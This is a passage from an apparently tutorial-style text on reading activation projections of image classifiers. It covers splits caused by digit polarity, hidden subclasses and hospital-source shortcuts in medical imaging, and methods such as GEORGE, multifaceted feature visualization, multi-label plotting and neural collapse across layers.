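An experiment could separate polarity from lighting with four versions of the images:

| Version | Polarity | Lighting |
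|---|---|---|
| Original images | Mixed | Uneven |
| Original images, light digits inverted | Uniform | Uneven |
| Contrast-normalised images | Mixed | Evened out |
| Contrast-normalised images, light digits inverted | Uniform | Evened out |

Someone would first have to mark each digit as dark or light. The designer would then train each network perhaps ten times on each version, with different random weights. If mixed polarity causes errors, inverting the light digits should raise accuracy whether or not the lighting is even. If uneven lighting causes them, normalisation should raise accuracy and inversion should add little. Inverting a random half of the images would serve as a control, since it alters as many images but leaves the polarities mixed.

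Even if accuracy clearly improves when all the images have the same polarity, this would not prove that the split caused the errors. Mixed polarity could produce both the split and the errors without one causing the other. The designer could test this by training on randomly inverted images and projecting the activations again. If accuracy rises while the two groups remain, the split was probably harmless.

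### Why two groups can be harmless

A network can give two distant groups the same class. Suppose one neuron in the last hidden layer outputs 4 for dark 3s, another outputs 4 for light 3s, and each outputs 0 for all other images. If the output layer adds the two values and subtracts 2, both kinds of 3 get a score of 2 and all other digits get −2. The groups lie far apart, at (4, 0) and (0, 4), but the network classifies both correctly.

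In the last hidden layer, no region that the network assigns to another digit can lie directly between two correctly classified groups of 3s. The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the difference between two classes' scores has the same form. Along a straight line between two points, that difference is a weighted average of its values at the ends. If "3" has the highest score at both ends, it therefore has the highest score everywhere on the line. A projection of the activations may well show 8s between the two groups, however.

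Earlier layers don't have this restriction, because the layers after them can combine their outputs in more complicated ways. Suppose one class lies at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and another at (0, 4) and (4, 0). No single weighted sum can separate them, but a network with one more hidden layer can.

Networks can reach high accuracy on SVHN without any special treatment of polarity. In the 2019 work on augmentation, a larger network trained without the augmentations selected by the search had a test error of 1.50%.

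A split can still do harm if one group is much smaller, because the network may have too few examples to learn it well. Suppose a class has 900 dark digits with 18 errors and 100 light digits with 12 errors. The error rate is 3% for the whole class, but 2% for the dark digits and 12% for the light ones. A designer should therefore compare the groups' error rates before changing anything. If the rates are similar and new inputs will contain the same mix of groups, the split may not need fixing.

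### Finding the cause of a split

A split can have at least five causes, and the right remedy depends on which one applies:

| Cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the projection | Compare the groups in activation space | Ignore the split |
| Wrong labels | Have someone label images from each group again without seeing the old labels | Correct the labels |
| Irrelevant property of the input | Change only that property and see whether the vectors move to the other group | If one group has more errors, remove the property or vary it in training |
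| Real subclasses | Have people sort the images without seeing the groups | Add examples of the weaker subclass, or give the subclasses their own labels |
| Difference in data source | Colour the points by source, and test on a source absent from training | Collect every class from every source |

The first cause to rule out is an artefact of the projection. Rauber and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely for their groups, which matched a visible property of the images, the polarity of the digits. That is a good argument against a random division, since t-SNE's only information about polarity came from the activation vectors. But t-SNE can also split a continuous range in two. If digits ran gradually from dark to light in activation space, the two halves could look like separate groups and would still differ in polarity.

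Nearest neighbours in activation space can show whether the groups are truly separate. Suppose the projection shows 120 of a class's images in one group and 80 in the other. For each image, the designer finds the ten nearest activation vectors of the same class. If the division were unrelated to the activations, images in the larger group would have about 60% of these neighbours in their own group. If the groups are truly separate, the share should be close to 100%, even for the images nearest to the gap. If the projection has torn a continuous range in two, those images would have many neighbours on the other side.

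Wrong labels are often obvious once the designer looks at the pictures, as with the tigers labelled "tiger cat" in ImageNet. If the data set is too large to inspect by eye, the designer can search for nearly identical images with different labels, because at least one label in each such pair must be wrong. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) reports such a search of a collection of brain scans, which found 5,786 pairs of near-duplicates. Ten pairs had conflicting labels.

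To test whether a property such as polarity explains a split, the designer can invert the dark 3s and run them through the network. If their vectors move into the group of light 3s, polarity is enough to explain the split. If they stop halfway, the two groups must also differ in something else, perhaps the typeface. This test is hard to apply to subclasses such as shop fronts and shop interiors, because changing a single property can't turn one into the other. For these, the designer can ask people to sort the pictures by eye. If their groups nearly match those in the projection, the split probably reflects a real difference in content.

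Whether a property is relevant depends on the task and on the inputs the network will receive, so the activations do not show it. A photographic negative of a 3 is still a 3, and house numbers appear both as dark digits on light backgrounds and as light digits on dark ones. A negative of a frog still shows a frog, but a network for ordinary photographs will hardly ever be given one.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) groups images by relevance scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the output for a given image. One outlying group consisted entirely of images with a band-aid. The method found this group automatically, but here too a person had to decide whether the network had a valid reason to treat the images differently. Relevance scores are more useful than activations here because a neuron can respond strongly to a band-aid without affecting the predicted class.

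### Groups that follow the source of the data

Medical images of the same disease can differ between hospitals because of the scanner, the stain or the file preparation, and a network may separate them for these reasons alone. The easiest check is to recolour the projection by hospital instead of by class. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) does this for small patches of tissue slides. For one model, Phikon-v2, the patches cluster more strongly by medical centre than by cancer type, and a point's position is nearly enough to identify its centre.

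*Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* compares how two models represent the same patches from a single class, one type of lung cancer. The patches come from five hospitals or other collection sites. Phikon-v2 separates the sites, but they largely overlap in Inception-V4, an older model, so the split depends on the model as well as the images. Simple classifiers trained to predict the site from the activations agreed with the projections. This check was useful because the two projections differed too much in shape to compare easily by eye.

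Asare ran several checks on a collection of 7,216 brain scans in four classes (three types of tumour, and no tumour), drawn from three older data sets, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. Asare trained six networks and used t-SNE and UMAP to project the last hidden layer's activations for 1,600 test images. Within the tumour classes, the images formed smaller groups according to their source data set.

The no-tumour class, which did not split, is more worrying. Br35H supplied 974 of its 1,124 training images and 391 of its 400 test images, while only 74 of the 3,399 tumour images in the training set matched that source. A network could label most of the no-tumour training images correctly just by recognising how Br35H images look. A designer who checks only the split classes would miss this. The 96 tumour images in the test set that matched Br35H would make a good check, since a network that relied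 on the source would tend to call them tumour-free.

Asare tested whether the activations contained information about the source by training a simple classifier on them to tell Figshare tumours from SARTAJ tumours. It was right for 82.3% to 86.4% of the images, depending on the network, compared with 71.4% for always naming the more common source. To find out whether the networks used the background, Asare blacked out either everything outside the brain or the brain itself. The networks' accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 points without the background, but fell to between 25.8% and 40.3% without the brain, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

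The networks thus relied mainly on the brain region, but they may still have used the source, because a scanner or file format can also change how the brain looks. Asare ran a stronger test on 1,675 new images from another public collection, after removing near-duplicates of the training images. The six networks scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the original test set, but between 77.6% and 95.0% on the new images.

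Of the six networks, the one whose activations revealed the source most clearly had the lowest accuracy on the new images, and the one whose activations revealed it least had the highest. Asare considers a connection plausible but unproven. The other four networks don't fit the pattern well, since the one with the second-clearest source information also had the second-best accuracy. Uncovering the problem also took more than the projection. Asare had already traced the images to their sources and could colour the points accordingly, which a designer without such records cannot do.

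Preprocessing all images in the same way may not remove these differences. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) preprocessed breast X-rays from three data sets identically and passed them through a network with fixed weights. They trained only a final layer to identify which data set each image came from, and it did so almost perfectly.

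The same activations were used to tell normal screening exams from suspicious ones. All normal exams came from one screening programme in Canada, and the two other data sets supplied only extra abnormal cases. A final layer could therefore do well in training by treating signs of an outside source as signs of disease. When the training data came only from the Canadian programme, a random suspicious exam had a 73.7% chance of scoring higher than a random normal one. After Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues added the outside cases, that chance fell to between 62.0% and 64.4% on the same Canadian test exams. We would expect such a shortcut to cause a fall like this, but the added cases also differ from screening exams in other ways, such as how obvious the cancers are.

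With only a few images per hospital, groups can appear to match hospitals by chance. *Towards Precision Medicine in Sinonasal Tumors* applies Fisher's exact test to groups in projections of measurements from MRI scans. The test gives the probability of a match at least as strong if group and hospital were unrelated. Some groups differed significantly by hospital (the smallest probability was 0.0003), but most showed no significant association with either hospital or tumour type.

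A significant match still doesn't show that the hospital's equipment is responsible, because hospitals also treat different patients. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes a way to rule out differences between patients. Several British hospitals each stained consecutive thin slices from the same tumour, and all the slices were scanned with the same type of scanner. The colours still varied considerably. If a network places such slices in separate groups, the disease cannot be the reason, and staining is by far the most likely cause.

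## How are classes with several distinct kinds of members handled?

Sometimes a class splits because it really has different kinds of members. Such a class is called multivariate, and each kind is a subclass, usually without its own label. In Garcia and colleagues' examples, the label "building" may cover both wooden houses and shopping centres, and "store" may cover photographs of both shop fronts and shop interiors.

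A network that classifies buildings very well may still produce quite different activations in its hidden layers for a house and a shopping centre, so this difference is not evidence that the network failed to learn suitable features.

### Why a class average misleads

A heatmap of class averages can hide the different kinds of members in a class. The heatmap is a coloured table with a row for each class and a column for each neuron, and each cell shows the neuron's average output for that class. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and half the images in the class "store" are shop fronts with the activation vector (1, 0), while the other half are interiors with (0, 1). The class average is (0.5, 0.5), which no image in the class has. In the heatmap, both neurons seem to respond moderately to stores, although each responds fully to one half of the class and not at all to the other. The row for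 stores would look the same if every image had the vector (0.5, 0.5).

Averages also mislead designers about which images are unusual. Every store in the example lies about 0.71 from the class average, while a stray image with the vector (0.5, 0.5) lies at distance 0. A designer who ranked images by their distance from the class average would mistake the stray image for the most typical store.

If one subclass is much smaller than the other, it barely affects the class average. With 90% fronts and 10% interiors, the average is (0.9, 0.1), which looks like a slightly noisy version of the fronts. Averaging each subclass separately would solve the problem, but the designer first has to find the subclasses.

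### Multifaceted feature visualization

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a way to find them while trying to improve activation maximization, a technique for creating a synthetic image that shows what a neuron responds to. The technique looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( a_j(x) - R(x) \right)$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the output of neuron $j$ for image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Starting from random pixels, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the colours to increase this difference. If the neuron stands for a multivariate class, one part of the image may develop towards one subclass and another part towards a different one, and the result is a jumble.

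Nguyen and colleagues gave the algorithm a different starting image for each subclass. For each class of ImageNet they examined, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
2. Reduce each activation vector to 50 numbers with PCA.
3. Project the results onto a plane with t-SNE.
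4. Divide the points into ten clusters with k-means. This algorithm places ten centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each of these blurry averages.

Averaging does less harm here than it does for a whole class, because the 15 images usually show the same kind of thing.

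For "movie theater", the synthetic images included rows of seats inside and the façade by day and by night. For "bow tie", they included ties on a white background, on one or two people, and on cats. The "grocery store" images showed shop fronts, a scene with a cashier, and rows of produce. For some of the produce images, the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. Many real training photographs labelled "grocery store" also show little except rows of fruit. If the network classifies one as "apple", it may be because the photograph deserves two labels.

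Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden neurons. They saw no clear differences among each neuron's images in the first two layers, but the images became increasingly varied from the third layer on. One neuron in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It may detect "something underwater", or the clusters may have been too coarse to separate these subjects. Two other visualization methods didn't show which explanation was correct.

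The number of clusters is the most arbitrary choice. When k-means is set to ten clusters, it returns ten whether a class has two kinds of members or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and describe finding the true number as an open problem. They averaged 15 images because this worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200, but they don't show the comparison. They also clustered the points on the t-SNE plane, so a group that t-SNE has split can end up as two clusters. A designer can repeat the procedure with several t-SNE runs and with 5, 10 and 20 clusters, then check whether the same groups appear when k-means uses the 50-number vectors directly.

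A missing subclass is hard to interpret too. When Nguyen and colleagues started the algorithm from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced a whole one. The network may never have linked the stuffing to the class, or whole peppers may be much more common in the training images. A designer can find out whether the network recognises stuffed peppers by running it on photographs of them.

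The method selects images by label, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, so an entire cluster could consist of misclassified images. To use the clusters for diagnosis, the designer should count the errors in each one.

### Errors hidden in a subclass

Suppose a network classifies 98% of one subclass correctly and 60% of another, and the first makes up 90% of the class. The accuracy for the whole class is

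$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.942$$

or 94.2%, which seems good. Out of 1,000 images, the network misclassifies 18 from the large subclass and 40 from the small one, so a tenth of the images accounts for more than two thirds of the errors. If the two subclasses are equally common where the network is used, accuracy there falls to 79%.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) defines hidden stratification as the presence of unrecognised subsets within a class. Its clearest example is a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every pneumothorax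 case in the test set as having a drain or not.

Overall, a random X-ray with a pneumothorax had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a random one without. The figure was 94% for cases with a drain but only 77% for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients, who are in far greater danger.

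A drain is easy to see and strongly associated with the label, so the network probably used it as a shortcut, although collapsed lungs with and without drains may also differ in size.

An expert noticed the drains by luck. The alternative is to choose the subclasses in advance and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture network that detected 98.1% of fractures overall. It detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the neck of the thigh bone, though there were only 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four of them. Labelling in advance doesn't depend on anyone noticing a pattern in the errors, but it takes a lot of expert time and misses any subclass nobody thought of.

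Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subclasses automatically. They applied k-means to each class's activation vectors, with two to five clusters, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A designer who selected both clusters in a projection would probably notice the difference.

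The method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Images with metal hardware made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and images with degenerative joint disease made up 12% and 8%. Yet the network gave an abnormal X-ray a higher score than a normal one 98% of the time when the abnormal X-ray showed hardware, and only 76% of the time when it showed degenerative disease. The labels were also poor, with only about 60% of the degenerative cases labelled "abnormal". A network can therefore have a serious hidden weakness even when the two clusters contain similar shares of each subclass.

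### Clustering within a class, then retraining

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, use clusters to correct the network as well as to examine it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Their method, GEORGE, minimises the average loss of the worst subclass:

$$\min_f \; \max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, z_i = c} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

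Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss for one input, $z_i$ is the subclass of input $i$, and $n_c$ is the number of training inputs in subclass $c$. Suppose a change to the network would turn the accuracies of the class with subclasses at 98% and 60% into 95% and 80%. Overall accuracy would fall from 94.2% to 93.5%, so a designer looking only at the average would reject the change, while one looking at the worst subclass would accept it.

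The subclasses $z_i$ are unknown, so GEORGE estimates them. It first trains a network in the usual way, takes the activation vectors of the last hidden layer, reduces their dimensionality with UMAP and clusters each class separately. It then trains a new network to minimise its loss on the worst cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small groups, which are frequently the ones with the most errors. But dividing a class into too many clusters creates spurious groups, some of which look bad by chance. They therefore choose the number of clusters using the silhouette, which for one point is

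$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the silhouette is 0.75. A value near 0 means that the point lies between two clusters. After choosing the number with the best silhouettes, GEORGE divides the clusters further to find small groups it may have missed, and discards those that seem spurious.

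A weak subclass should leave some trace in the activations. If two subclasses of one class produced the same distribution of activation vectors, the output layer would misclassify both equally often, so any gap in accuracy implies that the distributions differ. If a class has equal numbers of images from two subclasses, with accuracies of 98% and 60%, guessing "weak" for every misclassified image and "strong" for every other one would be right for 40% of the weak subclass and 98% of the strong one, or 69% overall. However, this guarantees only that the errors differ from the correct predictions, not that the weak subclass forms a compact cluster.

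Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on data with known subclasses, which they hid from the method:

| Data set | Classes | Rare subclass | Worst-subclass accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-subclass accuracy, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds, water birds | Land birds on water, water birds on land (5% of each class) | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | Blond faces, other faces | Blond men (6% of blond faces) | 40.3% | 53.7% |
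| Altered MNIST | Digits below 5, digits from 5 up | 8s, after the removal of 95% of them | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds and from 95.7% to 94.6% on CelebA. But the remaining gap in worst-subclass accuracy can be large. When Sohoni and colleagues trained with the true subclass labels on CelebA, worst-subclass accuracy reached 89.3%.

The clusters explain much of that gap. In every run on CelebA, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but the lower bound on the share of men in that cluster was only 14%. Out of 10,000 blond faces, 600 would be men, and a cluster that just met both thresholds would contain 528 of them and about 3,240 women. Giving more weight to this cluster helps the men, but most of the extra weight goes to women whom the network already classifies well.

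For the same reason, the clusters make the problem look smaller than it is. The ordinary CelebA network's accuracy was 56.7% on the worst cluster and 40.3% on the worst true subclass. The cluster figure is still far enough below the overall accuracy of 95.7% to be a useful warning.

Clusters can improve when the activations come from a different network. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's own activations with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. One cluster was then at least 93% blond men, and worst-subclass accuracy after retraining rose to 87.3%. But on the other data sets, the classifier's own activations worked better. Without subclass labels, a designer has no reliable way to know in advance which activations to use.

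Retraining didn't help on a collection of skin lesion photographs. About half of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to recognise. When Sohoni and colleagues counted only benign lesions without a patch, the chance that a malignant lesion outscored a benign one fell from 95.7% to 92.2%. When they counted only benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, it was 87.5%. GEORGE changed the 92.2% to 91.2% and the 87.5% to 87.6%, while training with the true subclass labels gave 92.3% and 87.5%.

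Even the true labels made no difference, so the problem is probably that these lesions are hard to tell from malignant ones, and giving them more weight can't change that. The clusters were still informative. In 70% of the runs, a separate cluster appeared in which at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy, although the network had no information about biopsies.

Part of GEORGE's benefit comes from deciding when to stop training. In another experiment, Sohoni and colleagues chose the best version of each network using the true subclass labels of the validation images, which are set aside for such decisions. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-subclass accuracy from 63.3% to 68.8% for ordinary training and from 76.2% to 83.8% for GEORGE. Labeling the subclasses of even a modest validation set is therefore worthwhile where possible.

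### Newer methods

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) divide each class without clustering. They train a network, then split each class into an "easy" group, which the network classifies correctly, and a "hard" group, which it doesn't. They extend the network to predict these groups as well as the classes, and can repeat the split. For a new image, the network then outputs a class and a path through the easy and hard groups.

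The method relies on rare subclasses being common among the errors. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the birds have the usual background for their class, and a network predicts the class that matches the background except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The share of errors that come from birds on an unusual background is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is $0.049 / 0.068$, or 72%, although such birds make up only 5% of the images. But such a network would misclassify 98% of the birds on an unusual background. The ordinary network of Sohoni and colleagues relied on the background much less, since it classified 63.3% of its worst subclass correctly in testing.

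In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the hard groups contained 82% of the land birds on water and 73% of the blond men, but only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. They report worst-subclass accuracies that match or approach those of the best existing methods. A hard group can also contain mislabelled and ambiguous images, which is a weakness for diagnosis. The designer still has to project and brush the group to find out whether its members have anything in common.

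Hospitals need such methods because their records often omit the properties that matter. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that most techniques for improving performance on the worst subclass assume that someone already knows the subclasses or can approximate them. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared clusters against recorded properties for a network that detects enlarged hearts. They clustered 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and the activations of a second, non-medical model. Each group could contain both healthy and diseased patients.

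Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on age, sex, other findings and similar records. The network detected 10% to 98% of enlarged hearts, depending on the cluster, compared with 39% to 60% across those groups.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. In the cluster with 61% accuracy, the network classified nearly every image as positive, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Because the clustering used the network's predictions, it could form such a group simply by collecting positive predictions, which grouping by age or sex can't do. The 61% accuracy is little more than the share of those positive predictions that were right.

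Other clusters are harder to dismiss. In one cluster of mostly heavy men, the network found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, though the margin of error was wide. Two clusters both contained many images with tubes and other support devices, but the network found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. None of the recorded properties explained the difference, so an expert would have to examine the images.

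Recorded properties can also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounts for this in breast X-rays. Networks missed more abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the tissue, even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to clustering activations because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant properties, such as small differences in how a machine took the image, so clusters may not reveal them. This is a fair objection to relying on clusters alone. But if such a property causes more errors, the activations must differ at least slightly between images with and without it, as the argument about accuracy gaps shows. The difference may be too small or too scattered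 for clustering to find.

A weak subclass may be fairly simple to correct once it has been identified. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines retraining only the output layer on new data while keeping the hidden layers fixed. It concludes that worst-group accuracy improves mainly because the groups are better balanced in the new data. Collecting more examples of the weak subclass and retraining the output layer is therefore a reasonable first attempt, at least when the subclass is weak because it has too few examples.

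### Inputs with several labels

A photograph of a street may have the labels "car", "person" and "bicycle" at once. A network for such inputs usually has a separate output for each label and assigns every label whose output exceeds a threshold.

Colouring methods for scatterplots usually assume one label per point and one colour per class, as *Interactive Context-Preserving Color Highlighting for Multiclass Scatterplots* (2023) does. The street photograph looks misplaced among the people if it is coloured as a car, and among the cars if it is coloured as a person. Giving each combination of labels its own colour is impractical because ten labels allow 1,023 combinations. Blending colours doesn't work well either, because a mixture of red and blue looks like a separate purple class.

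*Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) reports that in the last hidden layer of large networks, after long training, the vectors of inputs with a single label gather tightly around the average for that label. The vector of an input with several labels is a scaled average of the averages for its labels. If cars gather at (1, 0) and people at (0, 1), a photograph of both lies at some multiple of (0.5, 0.5). We would therefore expect a projection to show many such photographs between the two groups, which can look like confusion between the two classes even if the network assigns every label correctly.

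A better approach is to make one drawing per label, with every point in the same position, because a single mark for "misclassified" would hide which labels the network got right and wrong. In the drawing for "person", four colours can show whether the network correctly assigned the label, missed it, wrongly assigned it or correctly left it out. If the network gives the street photograph the labels "car" and "dog", its point is coloured as correct in the drawing for "car", missed in those for "person" and "bicycle", and wrongly assigned in the one for "dog".

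With hundreds of labels, the designer can highlight a few and leave the other points in muted colours. Another option is to draw outlines. *Clusterplot* (2021) mentions Bubble Sets, which draw a contour around the members of each set, and Euler diagrams, which use overlapping shapes. Overlapping outlines can show that a point has several labels, but the drawing soon becomes unreadable if the members of each label are widely scattered.

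The designer can measure the similarity of two inputs by dividing the number of labels they share by the number of different labels they have between them. An image labelled "car" and "person" and another labelled "car" and "bicycle" share one label out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Averaging this similarity over a point's nearest neighbours gives a multi-label version of the neighbourhood hit. Common labels can dominate the average, so the designer should also calculate the hit for each label separately. If 5% of the images have the label "bicycle", a neighbourhood hit of 30% for bicycles is six times what random placement would give.

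Labels that occur together also provide ready-made subclasses. The images labelled "person" include people with cars, people with dogs and people alone, and the designer can count the missed labels in each group without clustering. This count should separate the kinds of error, as the chest X-rays of Bissoto and colleagues show. The heart network was 80% accurate on images also labelled with oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 87% overall, but it found 47% of the enlarged hearts in both cases. Its accuracy may be lower on the oedema images only because enlarged hearts, which it often misses, are more common among patients with oedema.

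## Which layer should be examined, and what do other views of it add?

Most of the projections described so far show the last hidden layer. It is the natural place to look for errors because its activations are usually the output layer's only input. However, earlier layers may separate kinds of input that are close together in the last one, and these differences can help to explain an error. Projections also don't show which neurons make two inputs similar or different. Designers can recover some of this information by comparing several layers and examining individual neurons.

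### What changes with depth

In a trained network, the classes are usually easier to tell apart in later layers. For the SVHN perceptron, Rauber and colleagues report a neighbourhood hit of 52.78% in the first hidden layer and 67% in the last.

They also drew inter-layer trails, lines connecting each image's positions in the projections of successive layers. Suppose the network classifies a 3 as a 5. If the trail starts among the 3s and ends among the 5s, only the early layers kept the image apart from the 5s. If the trail runs among the 5s from the start, the designer should first look at the image itself and at the features the earliest layers respond to.

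Trails across layers are only useful if the layers' plots are comparable, and separate t-SNE runs can place the same group in different parts of the plot. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, reduced this problem by using PCA to reduce each layer's activations to 50 dimensions and using the same random seed for every run. They warn that the seed can still strongly affect where an isolated group appears. The relative position of groups that touch or overlap is likely to be more stable.

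One of their networks had 177 layers and classified the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Its classes separated at very different depths:

| Classes | Separate in the projection by |
|---|---|
| Trousers and, less clearly, bags | Layer 17 |
| Sandals from other footwear | Layer 69 |
| Sneakers from ankle boots | Layer 101 |
| T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts from one another | About layer 173 |

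The classes that separated last were also among the hardest to classify. The network correctly classified 987 of 1,000 test trousers but only 768 of 1,000 shirts.

These layer numbers don't carry over to other networks. The clothing network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, whereas a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, started from random weights. The CIFAR-10 network's projections showed no separate groups at layers 14 and 18, and groups only began to appear at layer 30. The cat and dog groups were still connected at layer 56, just before the output.

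How separate the classes look in a layer also differs from how accurately they can be classified from its activations. Hoyt and Owen trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer they examined. In the CIFAR-10 network, its test accuracy rose until layer 30 and barely changed afterwards. The later layers thus grouped the classes more neatly without enabling the simple classifier to label many more images correctly. A layer can't contain more information about an image than the layer before it, but it can arrange that information so that a simple classifier can use more of it.

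### Kinds within a class can merge

Up to layer 49 of the clothing network, the bags formed two widely separated groups. One contained purses with a handle well above the body, and the other contained clutches, which have no strap, and satchels with the strap close to the body. The groups had connected by about layer 91 and appeared to have merged by layers 163 to 173. The network was trained to distinguish bags from other clothing, not one kind of bag from another, so merging the groups does not increase its training loss.

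To find out whether the difference had really gone, Hoyt and Owen used a class-specific projection. For each class $k$, it applies PCA to that class's own activation vectors and keeps only the first direction:

$$\theta_k = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \left(\theta \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}_k)\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, and $\bar{x}_k$ is the average vector of class $k$. The product $\theta_k \cdot x_i$ gives each image a single score.

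The bags' scores had two clear peaks by layer 27. In the last layer examined, the peaks nearly touched, but the highest-scoring bags were still quite different in kind from the lowest-scoring ones. The sandals' scores also had two peaks in the intermediate layers and distinguished flat sandals from high-heeled ones, although t-SNE hadn't divided the sandals into clear groups. The trousers' scores had only one peak.

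Hoyt and Owen describe the scores as a ranking from the most to the least typical member of a class. Because $\theta_k$ and $-\theta_k$ fit the formula equally well, Hoyt and Owen choose the direction on which the class average scores higher than the average of all images. This choice can be nearly arbitrary for a class with two kinds of members. Suppose half the bags lie at (4, 0) and half at (0, 4), so their average is (2, 2). The bags at (4, 0) count as most typical if the average of all images is (0.4, 0.5), but the bags at (0, 4) do if it is (0.5, 0.4). A designer should therefore look at both ends of the ranking and not treat the "least typical" end as a list of odd images.

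### Neural collapse and what survives it

The merging bags are a mild case of a more general tendency. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe what happens when training continues after a network already classifies its training images correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activation vectors of each class converge towards the class average. The class averages themselves move to equal distances from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron when there are four classes. Measured from the average of all classes, the angle $\varphi$ between any two class averages then satisfies

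$$\cos \varphi = -\frac{1}{K - 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, $\varphi$ is about 96 degrees.

If the collapse were complete, every training image of a class would have the same vector in the last hidden layer. A projection of that layer then couldn't separate subclasses, such as purses from clutches or chest X-rays with a drain from those without one.

In practice, the collapse is often incomplete. Hoyt and Owen found that the angles between most pairs of classes approached 90 degrees in the later layers, but the classes formed long ellipsoids pointing towards a common centre rather than the compact spheres that neural collapse predicts. Before the last hidden layer, the angles could be much larger. The angle between cars and trucks, which the CIFAR-10 network often confused, seemed to exceed 90 degrees in layers 46 and 50, as if they were opposites.

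Even very small remaining differences can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the merged labels until the activations appeared to have collapsed. Clustering the activations still recovered the ten original classes with about 93% accuracy on the test images. However, the original classes are different kinds of object, so subtler subclasses may leave smaller differences in the activations.

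t-SNE does not preserve the spread of a group, so the designer should measure how far each class has collapsed in activation space. If images lie on average 0.1 from their class average and the class averages lie 10 apart, the differences within a class are only 1% of those between classes. Any groups within the class are then separated by very small differences, and the designer should check that they reappear on new images.

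### Choosing a layer

It makes sense to start with the last hidden layer, mark the errors there, and then follow the same inputs back through a few earlier layers. The output layer adds little, because its values are the network's class scores. For example, in the output layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Hoyt and Owen found some cats at one end of the dog group, and the network had misclassified these with high confidence.

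Intermediate layers are better for finding subclasses, as the bags and sandals show. But a split in an intermediate layer is weaker evidence about the cause of an error, because later layers may discard the difference. The designer can use the intermediate layer to identify the groups and then compare their error rates, as with any other split.

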